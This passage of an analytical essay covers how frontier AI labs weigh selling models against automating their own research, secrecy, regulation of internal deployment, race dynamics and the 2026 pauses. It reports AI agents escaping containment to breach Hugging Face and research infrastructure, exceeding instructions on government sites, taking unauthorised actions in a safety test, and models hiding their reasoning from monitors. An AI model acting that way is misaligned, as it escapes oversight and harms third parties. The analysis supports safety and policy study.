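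The code red came only about a month after Altman had called the automated researcher the core of OpenAI's research programme. It shows that a threat to ChatGPT could quickly change what many employees worked on. But the projects Altman reportedly postponed were other products, not automated research, so the episode is weaker evidence of a conflict between customers and research than it first seems. OpenAI didn't postpone advertising for long. It began showing ads in February 2026, although Altman had once called them a "last resort", and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year.

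In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app. The Wall Street Journal described this as part of an effort to concentrate on coding and business customers. This was another cut to a consumer product, and because video uses a lot of computing power, it freed capacity that could go to both paying businesses and researchers.

Commercial pressure affected the research behind GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's because it had found a quicker way to improve its models after the first stage of training. Scaling that method up would have taken more time and chips, and under strong market pressure OpenAI probably chose to release a less ambitious model sooner. Yet its total spending on research computing kept rising, so competition for customers seems to have changed the direction of research more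 than the amount.

Google may be another example. If defending its search business delayed its work on coding agents, its focus on existing customers may also have delayed the automation of its research.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went furthest towards selling its capacity. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has overhauled its business to rent out some of its data centres to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's strongest competitors. xAI could have used those chips for its own experiments. A lab that expected automated research to give it a decisive lead soon would presumably hesitate to rent them out. SpaceX may have had more chips than xAI's researchers could use well, but the decision at least shows that one frontier lab's owner found rental income more attractive than extra research.

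Anthropic was a buyer in that market. When it ran short of capacity, it bought expensive short-term capacity and accepted a lower profit margin, although it could have moved more chips from research to customers at no extra cost. At least some of its chips should be suitable for either use, since co-founder Tom Brown told investors that Anthropic now trains and serves Claude on all four major families of chips, according to Willison's transcript. The decision to buy more suggests that Anthropic considered its research too valuable to cut, which fits Rao's statement that it reserves a minimum amount of capacity for model development.

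One week in August provides limited evidence of how OpenAI uses research chips that suddenly become available. The company restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Increased allocations to other models in the same research offset about 85% of that fall.

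So researchers kept most of the chips. OpenAI commented that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". A week may also be too short to prepare chips to serve customers. But if research chips usually stay in research, much of the $150,000 is revenue that OpenAI could have earned but would not have tried to. Its researchers' agents would then compete for chips mainly with other research until managers next divide the whole supply.

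### Coding agents serve both sides

Some products, most clearly coding agents, reduce the conflict because both customers and researchers want them. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers paying for the tokens they use rather than for subscriptions. Agents use many more tokens than ordinary chat because they read files, write code, run it and try again. Landymore credits Anthropic's coding tools for the company's strong position among corporate customers. OpenAI has been catching up, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provided more than half of its revenue.

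The same agents write the labs' own code and fix their failed training runs. When a lab improves an agent for its customers, its researchers can use the better version immediately, and fixing a fault that researchers find in their own work can also improve the product. A purely commercial lab might therefore automate a good deal of AI research early on without intending to, because programming is valuable work that AI does well and AI research involves a lot of it.

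This weakens Erdil and Barnett's case about the order of automation, but not about total value. Programming is part of the broad market they describe, and it also makes up much of the *build* phase of AI research. A lab can start with that part of the market and partly automate its own research as a by-product.

Customers can also show a lab where its agents fail, because they bring unfamiliar software, vague instructions and problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. Code is especially useful for training because a computer can often check whether it runs and passes its tests. A record of an agent's failed attempts and the version that then worked could help the next model avoid the same mistakes.

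However, only some customer usage produces usable data. Many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their code, let alone train on it. Mowshowitz counts problems with data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter. Customers' work also differs from frontier research. A bank may give an agent thousands of ordinary bugs to fix, but it will rarely ask whether an odd result from a large training run deserves another week of experiments.

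The two markets may become more alike as agents improve. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said software engineers were becoming managers who supply the vision, judgment and feedback while agents do the coding. If customers want agents that can take over some of that judgment, serving them would help develop the abilities that automated research still lacks. But customers also want low prices, quick answers and software that works with their existing systems, and those improvements help research much less.

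Selling coding agents has another drawback that selling automated accountancy doesn't, because programmers at competing labs can use the agents to speed up their own work. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two companies three months apart, the leader sells the follower full access to its best agent. The follower then gets the same monthly help as the leader, so the gap stays at 3.2 units instead of growing to 10.7 over two years.

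The leader could still spend the money from the sale on chips, but its research would no longer widen its lead. The example exaggerates the problem, since a rival also needs enough chips to use the agent well, and labs can forbid certain uses of their models or hold back the best ones. A small competitor without a good agent of its own would gain the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic would gain much less from buying each other's products because each already has a strong agent.

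## Would a company keep its best research system to itself?

A lab that builds an excellent research agent can keep it for its own staff, sell it after a delay, sell a version that is worse at AI research, or sell the full system immediately. The example of two companies three months apart roughly shows how each choice affects the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower uses the best agent it can get, whether it builds that agent or buys it from the leader. The gap starts at 3.2 units.

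| The leader's choice | What it gains | What it gives up | Gap after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent | More chips for research, and secrecy | All revenue from the agent | 10.7 |
| Sell it three months late | Some revenue | The months when it had no competition | 10.7 |
| Sell it one month late | Most of the revenue | About half of the final gap | 5.9 |
| Sell a version no better at AI research than the follower's own agent | Revenue from most customers | Sales to AI developers | 10.7 |
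| Sell it in full at once | The most revenue | Any growth in the gap | 3.2 |

Delaying release by three months protects the lead as well as permanent secrecy does, because by then the follower has built an equally good agent. But customers might buy the follower's agent, and the leader would have given up its best months of sales. The leader could avoid this problem by selling a version that is weaker at AI research, if it can separate AI research from the rest of programming, which is difficult.

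The example leaves out the chips that revenue could buy, as well as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Distilling on a large scale requires access to the better model, so selling even a weakened version carries some risk.

### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what companies would do with AI that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

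The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected labs to keep these models internal and four expected public release. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, repeats this split and says the other six expected a mixture, such as selling a weaker model while keeping the best one. Even counting those six as expecting internal use gives only 16, not 17, so ten out of 20 is the safer figure.

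The most common reason for secrecy, which 12 interviewees mentioned, was that selling the system would help competitors. Ten mentioned the shortage of chips, and six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous capabilities. These numbers don't measure how much each reason mattered to people. At least two of the 12 who mentioned competition were not among the ten who clearly expected secrecy.

One former lab researcher thought that a future AI agent using $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' pay. At that rate, selling the computing power to customers would be the better deal only if it brought in more than ten times its cost. Anthropic earned a little over five times what it spent on serving customers in early 2026. The comparison favors keeping the system, but the tenfold return is a guess, and it would fall as a lab ran out of research worth doing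 at that price.

On the other side, interviewees mentioned the labs' need for revenue and investment in ten interviews, and the value of selling to outsiders who know their own fields in four. A researcher at a frontier lab argued that labs have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, which knows far more than they do about every field except AI. In three interviews, people doubted that a lab could keep its advantage secret, because employees leave, spies steal information and other people make the same discoveries.

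*AI Behind Closed Doors*, written a few months before the interviews, makes a stronger case for secrecy. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, when its income from selling access might look small. They also argue that secrecy is useful in itself, because rivals who don't know how far ahead the leader is can't respond. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, already plans something similar. It says it has "one goal and one product", so it may never sell the systems it builds along the way.

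That argument depends on an agent far better than any that labs are known to have. Field uses the term "incentive flip" for the point at which a system becomes more valuable inside the company than on the market. A lab could reach that point gradually, by moving more chips to its own research as its agents improved.

The interviews are better evidence of why a lab might keep a system than of how likely it is to do so. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found 15 of the 25 through papers and workshops on related subjects, and the other 10 through recommendations and personal contacts. People who take self-improving AI seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Field and colleagues deliberately included sceptics and don't claim to have found a consensus.

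Even if the sample were random, ten out of 20 would be consistent with anywhere from about 28% to 72% of researchers expecting secrecy. Field also worked out the categories of reasons without a second person to check them, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions on release.

### From internal use to public release

Labs were already using models internally before release when those models could do little research. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and that an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release on safety work and improvements. A delay before release is therefore poor evidence that a lab is keeping a research system to itself.

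More recent models followed the same pattern. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, cites the companies' own documents to show that staff used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the public could. Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because Anthropic has given exact dates for it.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour because it was worried about the model's abilities. It had never done such a check before internal use. On 7 April, the company announced that it would not release the model generally. Selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, but only for cybersecurity.

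On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It also gave its existing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering such a model too disruptive for the public to selling one.

Anthropic's staff therefore had Mythos Preview to themselves for six weeks, and the public waited 15 weeks for a model of that class. The public's wait was shorter than the six months for GPT-4, but labs may now achieve more in the same time. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 15 weeks as it used to make in 30, which is slightly more than six months.

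A company trying to keep Mythos-level abilities to itself would be unlikely to have released them so soon, or at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. Chips were still a constraint, so subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost for only the first two weeks. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them for it until it had enough capacity. This was a mild version of the shortage mentioned in ten of the interviews, and Anthropic rationed the model instead of withholding it.

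The prediction of secrecy looks wrong for Mythos 5, but it was about systems that are very good at AI research. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 didn't seem close to replacing its research staff. A system that could replace them would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to sell.

### A public model that won't help build a rival

The public did not get all of Fable 5's abilities either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for several risky subjects. One subject is the development of frontier language models, including pretraining software, systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly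 get a refusal unless they choose the older model as a fallback.

At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when this safeguard was active. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, under which the company would "limit Claude's effectiveness" for these requests. A researcher could have received worse help without knowing it. After an outcry, Anthropic told Wired it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, as Willison reported on 11 June.

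This is the third option in practice. Anthropic sold its best model but limited the model's help with the work that would most benefit a competing lab. Rivals got the previous model for that work, which amounts to selling them the new one late. The separation is incomplete, though. Anthropic says the classifiers are narrow and shouldn't affect most AI research, and a rival's engineers could still use Fable 5 for ordinary programming. They might also disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

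### Was the reason security or competition?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview in April "largely" for security reasons. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so a general release could have helped attackers. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction. In June, it said its safeguards against misuse had become strong enough for a general release, which fits the security explanation well.

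The restriction could have given Anthropic a competitive advantage even if the security reasons for it were good. In March, its research teams were already reporting large gains from Mythos Preview, which no outside customer could buy.

The block on frontier AI development is harder to interpret. Anthropic again cited risk, saying it feared speeding up AI development in general and helping other developers whose safeguards might be worse. It didn't say it wanted to protect its lead, but it noted that its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

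Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and their work also speeds up AI development. A company worried only about the overall pace would have had a reason to limit its own use too. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is a small limit compared with a standing block on outsiders. Competition was therefore probably part of the block's appeal, even if Anthropic sincerely believes that its rivals are less careful.

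On 12 June, the US Commerce Department restricted the models further, barring Anthropic on national security grounds from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered the company's own non-citizen employees, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Anthropic restored access (Fortune, 2026).

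In seven of the interviews in Field and colleagues' study, participants raised the possibility that governments might stop companies from keeping research systems to themselves. In June, the government instead stopped a company from selling one. If such orders become common, labs may be left with models they would have preferred to sell. Those models would be less useful internally if an order also barred some of the lab's own researchers from using them.

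### What regulators can see

When a company sells a model, outsiders learn a good deal about it, because customers complain, researchers test it and competitors examine it. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) reviewed American and European rules as of January 2026 and found three problems. The rules often leave unclear whether they apply to internal use. Companies assess their systems at fixed times or when they decide a change matters, but an internal system can change every day. And regulators usually can't find out for themselves which systems exist.

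California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use most directly. Both require a public report when a company makes a frontier model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state doesn't receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summary. Both laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

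Quarterly reporting is slow by the standards of 2026. Mythos Preview went from internal use to outside partners in six weeks, so a regulator who relied on the quarterly summaries could have learned about the model after those partners did.

The law is less certain in the European Union. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act can cover internal deployment, because it applies to systems a company puts into service for its "own use". They read its exemption for scientific research narrowly, so it wouldn't protect a company using AI to develop commercial models. Pistillo considers the question open. Kwon and Casper say that even if the Act applies, companies owe regulators detailed reports only on models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

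A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only when a model left its developer's control.

These laws do require companies to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports matter because an internal model can harm people outside the company. Field writes that in July 2026 an internal-only OpenAI model escaped from its restricted environment and compromised a third party's systems. But companies file these reports only after something has gone wrong, and the reports wouldn't reveal a system that was making research much faster without causing an incident.

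The rules therefore give companies a small extra reason for secrecy, since a lab that doesn't release a model avoids most public reporting about it. This probably matters much less than chips or competitors, but it means the public could be slow to notice if labs started keeping their best systems to themselves.

### When secrecy would pay

A lab gains most from keeping its agent to itself when the agent does a large part of the research and is clearly better than anything its rivals have. If a competitor already sells an equally good agent, the lab gives up revenue without slowing anyone down. A chip shortage and patient investors each strengthen the case for keeping the system private. A lab that has to show growing sales every quarter may have to release a system it would rather keep.

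The delay also has to be long enough to matter but short enough that the product can still sell. If rivals are three months behind, a lab gains little by waiting a year, because for the last nine months it would be withholding a system they could already match. A lab with a growing lead could wait longer, which would also make it harder for outsiders to check any agreement to slow down.

A lab has more reason to sell its best system if it can remove or block the abilities that would most help its rivals. Anthropic's June release suggests that, for now, labs will most likely sell customers a strong model and give their own researchers fuller access. This may stop working as agents improve, because an agent that can run a long software project for a bank will have many of the skills needed to run one for a competing lab. A lab would then have to block more of what its customers pay for or accept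 that it was helping its rivals.

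## Why do companies that call this dangerous keep going?

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In the same essay, he put building an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals. Similarly, Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI but treats automating research as vital to its business.

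Both companies argue that continuing is justified because automated researchers could make AI safer and the world will need well-behaved AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. They also argue that a lab that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to a rival.

### An automated safety researcher

OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. Its Superalignment team had the same hope in 2023.

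Pachocki adds that progress on safety has usually come from progress on capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made early AI assistants useful and became a basic alignment method. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, became possible only with reasoning models. He also doubts that people will soon have a good theory of how models behave in situations unlike their training, at least without help from more powerful AI.

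Claude agents did much better than two people in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, which is some evidence that AI can do alignment research. But that problem had a numerical score, which many alignment problems lack. Pachocki himself says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and it is very hard to measure whether a model will behave well when it thinks nobody is watching. Automated research might therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, even at a lab that divided its chips equally between them.

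OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. According to Pachocki, monitoring is already getting harder because OpenAI's models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down, so researchers learn less from reading it than they used to.

The plan is also somewhat circular, because a lab has to trust its automated researcher's work on alignment before it has solved alignment. In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark say they are least certain about this part of full recursive self-improvement. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't. Small flaws might instead grow from one generation to the next, and people might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

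### Defense against other AI

Pachocki calls defense the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming better than any person at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models available. Later, defenders may face agents that somebody has trained to do harm, or agents with goals of their own that trick or blackmail people into helping them. He also mentions engineered pathogens.

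Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview to secure their software, lends the argument some support. In the programme's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. But Anthropic also reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. If so, defenders may benefit more from extra time with the models they have than from a stronger model that finds more flaws.

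Pachocki himself warns that defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He thinks racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Defense is a reason to stay ahead of attackers, but not necessarily to get as far ahead as possible.

The companies building the defenses can also be the source of the danger. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker was involved. A lab that trains a stronger model to protect against such agents also has to contain that model during training and testing.

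### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Anthropic's June essay says a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A single lab could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mainly change who leads. Pachocki argues along the same lines, claiming that recursive self-improvement is "the only way to remain at the frontier."

But every lab can use this argument, including the least careful one. It also depends on each lab's judgement that it is more responsible than its rivals, and a lab is hardly neutral about that.

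In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton blames competition for pushing every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton, who left Anthropic at the end of August to join METR, thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks. A company has reason to drop such a pledge if it believes that stopping while others continue would achieve little.

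Employees can apply the same reasoning to themselves. A safety researcher may stay at a lab because a replacement would probably care less about safety. In October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), in which he admits to having fallen for "motivated reasoning" for years. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find a fix in time, which let him carry on with work he loved.

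Bengio's account gives staff good reason to distrust their own arguments for staying, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong. A lab without its most careful people might well be more dangerous. But staff also have some power because they might resign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused some of its work in August. People who leave can also keep working on safety elsewhere, as Benton did.

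Companies also have a financial motive, though they seldom offer it as a justification. Amodei was fairly frank about it in his January essay. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and described a "trap" in which such a "glittering prize" makes it very difficult for civilization to restrain the technology at all.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

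In the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the frontier labs wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need the option to buy time, but that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

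Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement's 1,171 signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other cofounders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

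The signatories didn't ask anyone to pause. They didn't say what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should decide, and they didn't commit their employers to anything. So a company could endorse every word without slowing down, which probably helps explain how so many people from rival labs could sign.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone, and said companies had to coordinate to slow it down.

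### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

A month before the statement, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify. That would require several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Favaro and Clark think checking compliance would be the hardest part of a pause. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips have many other uses. They write that the temptation to cheat is enormous because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Countries have verified arms-control agreements before, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the systems and the trust took decades.

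On CNN that week, Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal, Quartz reported.

These conditions are reasonable for a company that thinks pausing alone achieves little. They are also so strict that Anthropic may never have to pause, since one well-funded lab could prevent a pause by refusing to join. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November doesn't depend on what others do, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

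### Why two worried companies might both race

Two companies can both fear a disaster and still race towards it. Suppose each can either race or pace, where pacing means going no faster than safety work allows. They compete for a market worth 100. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20.

Racing also brings a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. The chance is the same whether one company races or both do, because the danger comes from the most advanced system. The table shows what each company can expect on average.

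| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **A races** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (64 rather than 50) or races (40 rather than 16). B faces the same choice, so both race and each expects 40, although each could have had 50 if both had paced.

If the chance of disaster rises to 40%, a company that races alone can expect only 48, so it would rather pace as long as the other does too. But if A expects B to race, A gets 30 by racing and 12 by pacing, so it races as well. Both companies would now prefer that everyone paced, but each will pace only if it trusts the other to do the same.

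### When pacing can last

Real companies can watch each other and change speed repeatedly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, analyse a version of the problem in which two companies do this continuously.

At every moment, each company picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. While the more capable company is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

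Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as they safely can. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait. Pacing can therefore require a leader to give up its lead.

Whether this lasts depends on the risk. In the simplest case, the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, and there are two cutoffs:

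(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Here *α* is how fast a company's profits rise when it develops at full speed, and *β* is how fast they fall when its rival does. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race instead of pacing. If the risk is below this, racing is worth the risk and pacing can't last. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a company loses by slowing down alone. If the risk is above this, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing regardless of the risk is no longer stable. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

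Suppose full-speed development raises a company's profits by 20% a year, its rival's development lowers them by 10%, and developing safely means going at half speed. The cutoffs are then a 5% and a 10% risk of disaster per year. In this invented example, two companies interested only in profit could rationally keep racing despite an almost 5% chance each year of losing everything. Companies in a very fast-growing industry could accept much more risk. If profits responded three times as strongly to development, the cutoffs would be 15% and 30%.

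The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. A disaster would presumably hurt many other people, so society would want the companies to pace even when the risk is much lower. Companies that cared about those people would also find pacing easier to sustain.

Faster safety work also helps, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If safety moved at 80% of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%. The benefit depends on the speed of safety relative to the top speed of capabilities, so automating alignment research makes pacing easier only if automation speeds up safety by a larger factor than capabilities. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

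### Why hidden models make cheating more tempting

So far, the analysis has assumed that each company can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it. A company that stops pacing gets a head start, because its rival keeps pacing until the first suspicious model comes out. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead the company can build before its rival responds.

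If the risk is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the delay. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 10%, if the companies also discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to about two years when the risk is 6% a year, but only about five months when it is 5.2%. In a faster-moving industry, where growth, risk and discounting were all three times as high, those limits would fall to about eight months and seven weeks.

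Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got a comparable model. Depending on the figures, a delay like that could be harmless or long enough to destroy an agreement. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see what labs have internally.

Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates the temptation to cheat on automated research. They assume that a hidden AI model earns nothing until its release, but a good research agent helps its owner straight away. They also cap the speed of development, so a company can't use its lead to go faster. If the compounding argument is right, a secret head start would keep growing. Finally, they assume that hidden models are harmless until release, but the Hugging Face attack has already shown otherwise.

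### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. The first slowdown began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

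OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed fairly quickly under stronger controls. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

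OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delay. Some of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the work.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its upcoming Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the chips Astra lost.

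OpenAI's figures imply that Astra started with only about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

That is a little unfair, because OpenAI was trying to contain one model, and moving researchers to less dangerous ones helped do that. But the restriction did almost nothing to slow AI research, because experiments on a weaker model can still produce a better training method for the next strong one. An agreement to pace the frontier would therefore have to limit total research compute, or at least say what labs may do with the chips that a restriction frees. OpenAI similarly says that debates about pacing should include this question.

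The Astra restriction didn't delay the product for long either. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Customers used it so heavily that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

OpenAI paused again later that month. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

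In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and gave a different cause, that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access, and it can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

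| Start | Cause | What OpenAI restricted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Agents compromised research infrastructure; the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Some work resumed under stronger controls; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
| 7 August | Signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Astra, to more secure environments | Other models took up about 85% of the lost computing power; GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September |
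| 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, until 1 October | Training resumed without live internet access |

### Did rivals slow down too?

Four days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan, it did so after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

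Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Few AI companies would give up that much product work just for appearances.

In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause, which suggests that the other big labs hadn't announced one yet. After Amodei called for pacing that month, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all spoke in favour of it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at about the time OpenAI's September pause ended. Google must have done most of the work on that model earlier, so the timing doesn't show that it ignored the calls for pacing, but a customer would have seen one company pausing and another releasing a stronger model.

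The pauses refute the crudest version of the incentive argument, that no company can ever slow down unless all the others do. A lab can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks. The danger was also partly to the companies themselves, since a company whose models break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, resignations and nervous investors, even if its rivals are doing fine. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time.

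However, neither company stopped, as Axios pointed out, and both acted only after something had gone wrong. This was closer to fixing a fault than to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, where companies hold back before a disaster and keep doing so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that labs needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

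Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees more promise in what OpenAI did. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. But each lab currently sets its own standard and decides when it has met it, so a lab in a hurry could fairly easily persuade itself that it has.

### From promises to an accord

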